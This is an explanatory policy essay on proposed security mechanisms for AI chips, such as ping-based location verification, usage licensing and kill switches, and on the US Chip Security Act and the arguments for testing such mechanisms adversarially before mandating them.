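# Independent adversarial review of mandated security mechanisms before they go into AI hardware

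## What is proposed for AI chips, and what independent adversarial review means

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the chips sold abroad, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. Governments are now considering rules that would require the chips themselves to report their location or to limit how their owners use them. A mandated mechanism is a security feature that a law or regulation requires a product to contain, whether or not its owner wants it. The nearest to becoming law is the location check in the Chip Security Act, a US bill that lawmakers were considering for the Senate's annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite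 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Governments have required or legally protected such mechanisms before, and outside researchers often broke them. This happened with key escrow, where a third party holds a key that can unlock a user's encrypted data, and with copy protection, which restricts what a device's owner can do with the content or functions on it. That record raises the question of who should first try to break a security feature that a government may soon require in AI chips, and when. Some people think no such mechanism should be compulsory. Others think location checks are urgent enough to require now. A third group wants independent attackers to try to break the mechanism before any law requires it.

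Smuggling makes the proposals urgent, but its scale is uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed a little over ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Estimates of the rest come from statistical models and depend on how much of the trade is assumed to be hidden. If nine tenths is hidden, for example, the total is ten times what has been exposed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported an earlier estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Trade statistics provide a partial check.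 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a likely sign of smuggling on that route. Chips can be hard to trace even within a single company. According to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. When senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the number of chips sent to Megaspeed in December 2026, they did not get one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony,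 Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

### Location verification

Location verification means checking where an exported chip is, and some methods need no electronics. Tavenner describes work by CSET researchers who compared inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Ping-based verification measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to reach a trusted server, which sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server.

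Inspectors can't see what happens to chips between visits. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved, but that was empty when the inspectors came back a week or two later. He used the story to argue for checks built into the chip. A chip could find its location by satellite, as phones do, but the signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, and a cheat can fake them for as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Methods that infer a chip's position from nearby networks depend on infrastructure that is also easy to manipulate.

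Ping-based verification avoids both problems because it rests on how fast a signal can travel. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a device key in the chip. This is a secret, different in every chip, that lets the chip prove its identity. Anyone with the matching public number can check the chip's signatures without learning the secret.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
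3. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and returns the signed reply at once. Since the number is new each time, an old recorded reply is useless.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature, and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed, the chip can be at most *d* = *v* × *t* / 2 away, because the signal has to go out and come back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip covers at most about 2,000 km, which puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server.

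The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to compute its signature. The server cannot safely subtract these delays because it cannot distinguish a slow network from a long cable, so each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius. IAPS therefore puts the precision of such methods at anywhere from about 10 km to about 1,000 km. A verifier can shrink the circle by assuming delays typical of the public internet, but the result then depends on that assumption. IAPS warns that a private line over dark fibre, meaning cable without the usual congestion and routing, can be faster than the verifier expects. A bound based only on physics would have to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which would expand the circle in the example to 1,500 km.

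Moving the server closer to the chip makes the location estimate much more precise. Foster proposes putting a trusted device inside the data centre to check perhaps 100,000 chips one by one. A reply within 10 microseconds, a thousandth of the time in the example, shows that a chip is within a mile of the device. This requires a trusted device in every building, whereas a network of servers spread around the world would need far fewer. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that under five hundred servers could give good accuracy globally, and IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

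The 10-millisecond reply shows that something holding the chip's device key was within 1,000 km of the server at that moment. Delay can only enlarge that radius, so a chip's holder who slows the replies makes the chip look further away or impossible to place, which is itself a reason to investigate. Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the server is from the places to be ruled out. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the nearest part of Hainan, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out mainland China.

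The timing doesn't show where in the circle the chip is or where it was yesterday. A chip that never replies may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it may be switched off. The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a large gap. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which Grunewald describes as generally legal, and a location check would have found every rented chip where it was supposed to be. In November 2026 the US government banned Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy, but timing a ping cannot detect a breach of that rule.

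Some location checks are required by the chip's seller rather than mandated by law. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, for example, lets customers show the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool, and that it already covered more than 100,000 processors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia can change or drop this condition if it turns out to work badly, whereas a legal requirement takes longer to undo.

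### Usage licensing and the guarded processor

Unlike location verification, usage licensing would prevent a chip from working fully without a valid, renewable authorisation. In Foster's version, the chip checks for a licence each time it starts up and compares the expiry date with a timer that the owner cannot reset. A licence might last six months, and once it lapses the chip will not start. Because the chip does not need a constant connection to the issuer, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the same idea "offline licensing".

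The scheme requires more of the chip than a ping does, because the chip must prevent anyone from skipping the check at start-up, turning back the timer, or reinstalling an older version of the software that lacked the check. Foster called the need for a compulsory secure start-up a delicate issue that he had not fully resolved. He also suggests splitting the key that issues licences among, for example, six countries, so that any four together could grant a licence and no single government could withhold one.

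Location checks can be combined with licensing. "Region locking" disables or slows a chip when nobody can verify its location; IAPS notes that printer cartridges already work on a regional basis. The Chip Security Act does not go this far, and its text, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. An error in a location check produces a wrong report, which an investigator can look into, but an error in a licensing system can halt a data centre whose owner has done nothing wrong.

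The most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG, adds a second processor to monitor the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places this "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions that pass in and out. It can then sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a company trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact figure. It can also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above some size unless the owner holds a licence. The people who set those rules could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

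Parts of this exist already. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to be closed even to the machine's operator, and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what the device is and what software it runs. FlexHEG would extend that protection to everything around the chip. Both processors and their memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with sensors. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestations, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor might need an update to its firmware, the software built into it, about every three months, and would block the AI chip if none arrived.

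Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and auditable so that rival states could trust it. They also want it to resist tampering by a state. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

How hard it is to fix a flaw found late depends on which of these designs a government picks. A ping-based check may need only new firmware on existing chips, which the manufacturer can correct with an update. But no update can replace a badly designed enclosure or an unreliable sensor once the hardware is in data centres around the world. The case for early adversarial review is therefore much stronger for flexHEG than for a ping-based check.

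### What counts as independent adversarial review

In an independent adversarial review, people try to defeat a security mechanism, and neither their pay nor their freedom to publish depends on whether they succeed. Reviewers who are paid the same either way have no financial reason to stop looking for flaws, and if they are free to publish, nobody can suppress what they find. Suppose a government has drafted a rule requiring ping-based verification and a manufacturer has a working prototype. The prototype could go through several other procedures, and officials could honestly describe any of them as scrutiny.

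The manufacturer will certainly do internal testing. Its engineers know the design better than anyone and can begin before a chip exists, but their employer sets the deadline and decides who learns the results. The same limits can apply to a red team, a group commissioned to attack a system as a real opponent would, because its members may be the manufacturer's own employees rather than outsiders who are free to test as they choose.

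In a public consultation, the government publishes its draft and invites comments. Cryptographers may well send in good objections, but they can't determine from a document whether a laboratory could read the device key out of the finished chip.

Certification is a formal finding, usually by a licensed laboratory, that a product meets a written standard. The laboratory examines the chip itself, but it checks only whether the chip conforms to the standard. A chip can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to an attack that the people who wrote the standard did not think of. The manufacturer also commonly pays for the work.

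The remaining option is a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment to anyone who reports a flaw. It brings in outsiders who make real attacks, and it can attract many of them to web software, which anyone can probe from home. The purchases of AI chips that Grunewald attributes to Megaspeed work out at roughly $34,000 a chip, and few researchers will spend that on something they expect to ruin. A year without reports could mean either that the chip is sound or that nobody opened one. In a commissioned review, someone with the necessary equipment has agreed to examine the chip.

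Reviewers can delay publishing a flaw through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and the public after an agreed time. This gives the maker time to repair the flaw but doesn't let it block publication.

### When the holder of the chip is the opponent

A report that reviewers could not break a mechanism means little unless it describes what they had to work with. A threat model provides this description by stating which attackers the mechanism must withstand and what access and resources those attackers have. For most commercial security products, the owner is on the defender's side. For example, a bank that buys a firewall wants it to work, so it installs the updates and locks the server room.

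The person who has an AI chip may be the one trying to defeat its mandated security mechanism. They can study the chip for as long as they like, control its power and network connection, and sacrifice a few units to learn how the rest work. Phone makers face a milder version of this problem when customers try to remove restrictions from their own phones, and Foster is encouraged by how hard that has become on recent iPhones. The stakes are much higher for a smuggler of AI chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with physical access could extract the keys on which ping-based checks depend. James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG proposal, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove.

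Both statements can be true because they concern different opponents. IAPS considers even the weaker location methods probably adequate for a company that strongly fears being caught, such as a closely supervised multinational, but inadequate for anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that designers plan for well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. The same ping could be sufficient against a reseller seeking a quick profit but fail against a government laboratory, so a rule that requires only a "secure" mechanism gives reviewers nothing specific to test.

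The number of chips an attack would unlock matters as much as the attack's difficulty. If a skilled team needs two weeks to extract a key that works on only one chip, smuggling 50,000 chips that way is impractical, and the mechanism remains mostly effective. A class break, which is a single discovery that defeats every device of a type with little extra effort per device, might take far longer to find but would be much worse.

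Chip owners have a different threat model, in which the danger comes from the mechanism itself. O'Gara and colleagues list leaked trade secrets and government surveillance among the risks of a careless design. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Usage licensing also exposes owners to risk from the system that issues the licences, which reviewers would miss if they attacked only the chip. A thief or hostile official who gained control of that system might be able to withhold renewals from thousands of lawful chips.

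## The view that no such mechanism should be mandated

Opponents of any mandate consider the danger to lawful owners reason enough not to impose one. They argue that a control that acts on a chip without its owner's agreement will eventually be used by the wrong person, and that requiring the same control in every chip spreads the damage as widely as possible. Nvidia has made this argument about AI chips, and cryptographers had already developed the general version in disputes over encryption.

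### Nvidia's objection to built-in controls

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes the "kill switch", a built-in control that could disable a chip remotely without its owner's consent. Nvidia's processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI data centres. Engineers protect such systems through defence in depth, layering safeguards so that no single weakness can bring everything down. A kill switch creates such a weakness, because whoever controls it can stop every chip that has one.

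Nvidia calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It adds that companies are normally expected by law to remove vulnerabilities, and that governments and industry worked together to eliminate the risk when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary computer processors. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government design with built-in key escrow, which the government abandoned after researchers found flaws in it.

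The argument about single points of failure is convincing for a remote off-switch. Someone who stole the means of sending the command could shut down hospitals and data centres together, and a more reliable switch would make the damage worse. An attack on usage licensing would do harm more slowly. If an attacker disabled the office that issues six-month licences, each chip would keep working until its licence expired. With renewals spread evenly over the six months, about 4% of chips would stop in the first week, which leaves some time to recover. Foster's plan to split the issuing key also helps, since three of the six countries would have to refuse before a renewal failed.

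A chip that only answers timing requests has no command that stops it. If the server failed, the chips would keep working normally, but investigators would lose track of them. The remaining danger is that a mistake in the code that receives the requests could let an intruder into the machine. Tech Policy Press raises this worry about any "call home" feature. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the check could use Nvidia's existing secure channels for managing fleets of chips. That would reduce the new code but not eliminate it.

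Permanence is less of a worry for a timing check, because the manufacturer can usually correct it with an update. Nvidia doesn't discuss timing checks in its statement, and the most forceful part is about kill switches, which the leading bill, the Chip Security Act, rules out. Nvidia does object to features that users can't refuse, which would include a compulsory ping. It accepts location and monitoring features if they are optional software under the user's control.

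### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

In 2015, the director of the FBI and the British prime minister were calling for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages and devices. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a reply by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, concluded that such access would make everyone less secure. One of the fifteen was Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented the type of cryptography behind a chip's signed replies. Part of the paper's case applies only to encryption. For example, guaranteed access would force secure messaging services to stop deleting each key after use, but a chip that reports its location has no messages to unlock. Three of the paper's premises, however, are general enough to apply to AI chips.

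One argument against a mandate is that complexity creates flaws, because every new feature can interact with others in ways its designers did not foresee. Police access would have required hundreds of thousands of developers to deploy and test new features, and secrecy about their use would have made the testing harder. The US National Security Agency (NSA) examined telephone switches that manufacturers had built to comply with wiretapping rules, and found security problems in every switch submitted. Abelson and colleagues' source for this finding is a private communication from a former NSA official to one of them, and they do not give the number of switches or the severity of the problems.

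A timing check adds relatively little complexity because it has only a few steps, which a handful of chip designers would implement. Licensing adds much more, both inside the chip and in the office that must keep issuing licences for years. An off-switch may be simple inside the chip, but it needs a command channel that always works for the government and never for anyone else.

The cryptographers also warned that if one set of keys opens everyone's data, a thief who takes the keys can open everything. Security engineers would normally keep such keys offline or split them among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues thought this impractical because police wanted access quickly. An off-switch meant for emergencies would have the same problem, since it would also have to work quickly. Licensing could avoid it, because an office that renews licences twice a year doesn't need quick access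 to its keys.

A thief who broke into the server used in a timing check would find a record of where the world's AI chips are, but no master key. Tech Policy Press warns that tracking could broadcast sensitive locations. *Keys under doormats* describes a precedent in which Chinese hackers broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of China's agents the United States was watching. A record accurate only to within 1,000 km would be much less useful to a spy, but a more precise one would be worth protecting.

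The remaining premise is that nobody can ensure that only the intended party uses the access. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. They used a wiretapping function, intended for lawful surveillance, in a telephone switch that Vodafone Greece had bought from Ericsson. Vodafone had never ordered the function, which came with an upgrade in 2003. Because the company had not arranged to do any wiretapping, it could not use the function's auditing features. The tapping was discovered only after some text messages were not delivered.

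Much like Vodafone, the owner of an AI chip with a dormant off-switch would have a powerful function that it did not request and might be unable to monitor. Usage licensing shares part of the problem, because an intruder at the issuing office could deny an owner a renewal, though not read the owner's data. The Greek case is a poor guide to timing checks, because an intruder who took over the server would learn roughly where chips are but could do nothing else to them unless the code had a further flaw.

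### Whether foreign buyers would still trust the chips

Even a flawless mechanism could drive customers away from American companies. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could reveal their users' locations or allow someone to disable them remotely. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors, so its August statement was relevant in Beijing as well as in Congress.

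CSIS expects similar suspicion elsewhere. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they feared US control through its software. Chipmakers in Europe or Israel could present themselves as neutral, even if their products were no better. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make it look as if the US were tightening its control over American AI technology.

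The H20 episode is weaker evidence than it first appears. Suspicion arose even though no law required the chip to report anything, so rejecting a mandate would not necessarily prevent it. Beijing also has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, since it is investing heavily in domestic suppliers. The F-35 is an imperfect comparison because cost and a wish for strategic autonomy also influenced those governments. Companies that support the Chip Security Act disputed the prediction of lost sales in a letter, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. These companies also sell abroad or hope to, so both sides of the industry have a commercial interest in the question.

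Still, a foreign government could reasonably distinguish between the designs. A buyer whose chips contain an off-switch, or need a licence that Washington controls, could lose its computing power in a diplomatic dispute. A buyer whose chips contain only a timing check gives up just some privacy about where they are. The trust argument is therefore strongest against designs that could cut off a buyer's computing power, although a buyer may not believe assurances that a chip contains only a timing check.

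### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The industry's other objection is practical. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". CSIS points out that the bill as introduced in 2025 allowed 180 days to put location verification in place, whereas major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. It adds that many data centres have intermittent internet connections or none, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip may fail to reply for innocent reasons. It also says that the worldwide network of trusted servers the scheme needs did not exist.

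These difficulties are real, but not all of them apply to a timing check. The two to three years are for redesigning hardware, which a firmware update does not require. Critics whom CSIS describes also say that operators could deceive the system by routing traffic through intermediaries or adding delays, but both would lengthen the round trip, so neither could make a chip seem nearer than it is. The same analysis estimates that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is less than a fortieth of the cost of designing one leading AI chip, which is more than $500 million. For data centres without an internet connection, the bill would let companies use inspections instead.

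Nvidia may also have been more confident in private than its association was in public. Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, Newsroom America reported. This is one supporter's recollection of private conversations, and even if accurate, it answers only the claim that the measures are infeasible. A company could know how to build a location check without knowing whether it would withstand a determined smuggler.

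Nvidia's own products make the recollection more plausible. When it announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. By 30 November 2026, when it made the tool compulsory for some foreign cloud providers, Nvidia was presenting it as technology to "combat smuggling and diversion" that customers could use in audits by the US export-control agency. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was preparing to face questions from Congress that week, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026).

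Requiring customers to run Fleet Intelligence is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's insistence on optional features. A cloud provider that must run the software to get the chips can refuse only by buying from another supplier. Nvidia could reply that Fleet Intelligence cannot shut anything down, but a legally required timing check could not do so either. The main remaining difference is that a law is harder to change than a condition of sale.

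Nvidia also has money at stake. Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in December 2025, while technology executives were seeking favourable policies, including limited chip sales to China (Fortune, 2025). When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, Huang was telling reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having spent years boosting profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This history is a good reason to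 check Nvidia's factual claims about smuggling and feasibility, but it does not refute the argument about single points of failure, which cryptographers who were not selling AI chips had made in 2015.

### Why a review might not rescue a mandate

Opponents of kill switches have a principled reason to reject the compromise of having independent attackers test a mechanism before it is required. Reviewers look for ways the mechanism fails to do its job, but these opponents object to the job itself. An off-switch that passed every test would still let whoever controlled it, now or later, shut down chips against their owners' wishes. A foreign buyer who distrusts the US government would also feel no safer knowing that its control over the chips works reliably.

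Reviewers can also miss flaws for years. *Keys under doormats* gives the example of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a short exchange of messages through which two computers prove their identities to each other. Its designers published it in 1978, and a researcher found a security flaw in 1995. A timing check on AI chips also relies on a short exchange that proves identity, so its simplicity alone does not guarantee that it is secure. In another case, an IBM researcher pointed out weaknesses in 2010 in a design for lawful wiretapping on internet networks. The design had been public for several years, and several European carriers had already installed insecure versions.

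Removing a flaw can then take longer than finding it. In the 1990s, US export controls kept strong encryption out of many products sold abroad, so developers built weaker versions to comply. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, but Abelson and colleagues reported that the deliberate weaknesses were still causing vulnerabilities in web encryption in 2015, because website operators did not want to lose visitors with old software. Opponents of a mandate see this as a warning that a rule can damage security long after it is relaxed. A review before the rule took effect might have identified the weakness, but fixing it would have meant changing the rule, which required it.

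A rule can also expand after reviewers have approved its first version. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act as introduced has a second phase in which officials would study further mechanisms, such as tamper resistance or reduced performance, and could require them within two years. A favourable review of a timing check would not show whether those additions are safe.

Not everyone who objects to a mandate thinks all mandates should be ruled out. Abelson and colleagues asked governments to publish concrete technical requirements for outsiders to analyse, and told legislators to reject any proposal that came without them. CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead an independent feasibility review before any rule on chips. Proper testing would answer the Semiconductor Industry Association's complaint that the mechanisms are untested, but not Nvidia's complaint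 about kill switches, because a successful test would only confirm that the switch works.

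## The view that location checks should be required now

People who think location checks should be required immediately want a legal duty to show that exported chips have not ended up in China or another restricted country. This is narrower than requiring kill switches, and they do not dispute Nvidia's position on those. They expect smugglers to evade the checks sometimes, but they want Congress to require them anyway because chips are so easy to lose track of under the present system.

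A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told Tavenner that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls, relying on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. BIS's resources are extremely constrained, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export.

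### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The original text was short and gave officials little time. In June 2026 he filed a much longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both versions cover advanced AI chips already under export control, and computers containing them. The deadlines below run from the day the bill becomes law, unless the table lists another starting point.

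| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Study before the requirement | None | Report to Congress within 210 days |
| Draft rule for public comment | None specified | Within 270 days |
| Requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year, with the final rule |
| What satisfies it | A mechanism on the product that verifies location | Audits, company declarations, pings or other approved methods |
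| Study of tampering, new vulnerabilities and the cost of circumvention at scale | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate, within two years of the study | Commerce may require them, within two years of the study |
| Off-switches | No clause against them | Nobody may read the law as directing Commerce to require one |

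If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by 29 July 2027, publish a draft rule by 27 September, and impose the requirement by the end of 2027. Officials could move faster.

The June text gives the first study a good deal of influence over the rule. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text changed this to "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the 210-day report. If the officials who write the report overlook a weakness, they are likely to carry it into the rule. All three versions limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so Commerce would have to use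 existing techniques.

A company might comply without using a ping. Under the June text, inspectors could periodically audit or count the chips at the buyer's approved site. A company headquartered in the United States, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, could instead periodically declare that it has accounted for every chip. The bill calls this declaration an attestation, a word engineers use for a signed statement by a device. An American company that chose this route would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Ping-based location verification is another option, and Commerce could accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

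Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company in Norway might only have to file declarations, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to answer pings. This variety limits the damage from any single flaw, because an inspector could still catch someone who defeats the ping software. However, Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, so that a dishonest operator can't prepare for them.

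A check can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a chip being switched off or losing its connection. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it must take into account the time they reasonably need to verify or repair the mechanism first. That time would help operators with innocent failures, but it would also give smugglers a delay before anyone started looking.

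### What the bill rules out

The June text specifies that it must not be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing is the region locking described earlier), or one that would "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity. It also must not be read as mandating a form of location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware.

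The May 2025 text had none of these limits. It even directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. Nvidia published its statement against kill switches three months after Huizenga introduced that version, so its objection applied more to that version than to the current one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes too far when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. One clause stops officials from treating the law as an order to require a kill switch, but that is weaker than a ban, especially as another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The hardware clause covers only location verification, so it would not clearly prevent Commerce from requiring tamper-resistant hardware as one of the later enhancements.

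Commerce could waive the requirements, but mainly for commercial and strategic reasons. It would have to find that they unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures. Commerce could presumably amend its own rule if researchers broke a mechanism, but no clause requires it to suspend a mechanism that has stopped working.

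### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). By mid-July, lawmakers were trying to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing was condemning the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Adding a measure to the defence bill greatly improves its chances of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

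Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. The other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Senator Warren supports all three. At the 3 December hearing with Jensen Huang, she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

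The House text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December. Any chip provisions in it will become law only if both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. Negotiators could also have changed the wording that Huizenga filed in June, so the June timetable is best treated as a detailed proposal.

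### When officials would have to study tampering

Under both versions of the Chip Security Act, Commerce could require location checks before studying how easily someone could defeat them. Under the May 2025 text, that study could come about six months after the requirement. The June text lengthens the gap to a year but adds a general study and a round of public comment before the rule takes effect.

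For the study due at two years, officials must analyse how susceptible the methods are to tampering, whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much it would cost to circumvent them at scale. An adversarial reviewer would ask the same questions, but the first two apply to possible enhancements, such as better protection against tampering, and not directly to the location checks that would already be in force. The cost estimate is broader because it includes tampering with any chip the law covers.

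For the 210-day report, by contrast, Commerce must consult chip companies, universities, government research centres and experts in hardware security, cybersecurity and privacy. It must also recommend mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling". The text doesn't require anyone to try to break these mechanisms, so Commerce could meet its obligations by collecting expert comments on a design that nobody had attacked. The text does allow such an attempt, and an official could reasonably conclude that the effectiveness requirement calls for one.

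This makes the cybersecurity clause hard to apply. Commerce cannot know whether a mechanism would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's security until someone has looked for the vulnerabilities it introduces. The only such analysis the bill mandates comes a year after the requirement.

The expected budget gives little sign that Congress plans a large testing programme. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the committee-approved version of the bill, at an average of $240,000 each a year. Their cost of $12 million over five years is the entire estimate of new spending that Congress would need to fund, so the estimate includes nothing for outside laboratories or for chips that reviewers might destroy.

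### The reply to the Clipper comparison

Supporters must also answer the charge that they are repeating the mistake of the Clipper chip, a government encryption device from the 1990s that was abandoned. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives three reasons why a ping-based check is different. It needs only a software update, while Clipper required new cryptographic hardware in devices. It cannot read what a chip is computing, but Clipper was meant to make private communications readable. Companies would also run the process openly, unlike Clipper, which was a classified programme with a secret algorithm.

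The point about data is the most convincing, since a ping check has no master key to steal. The point about hardware is also sound for a ping check, but it would be less reassuring if Commerce later required tamper-resistant hardware.

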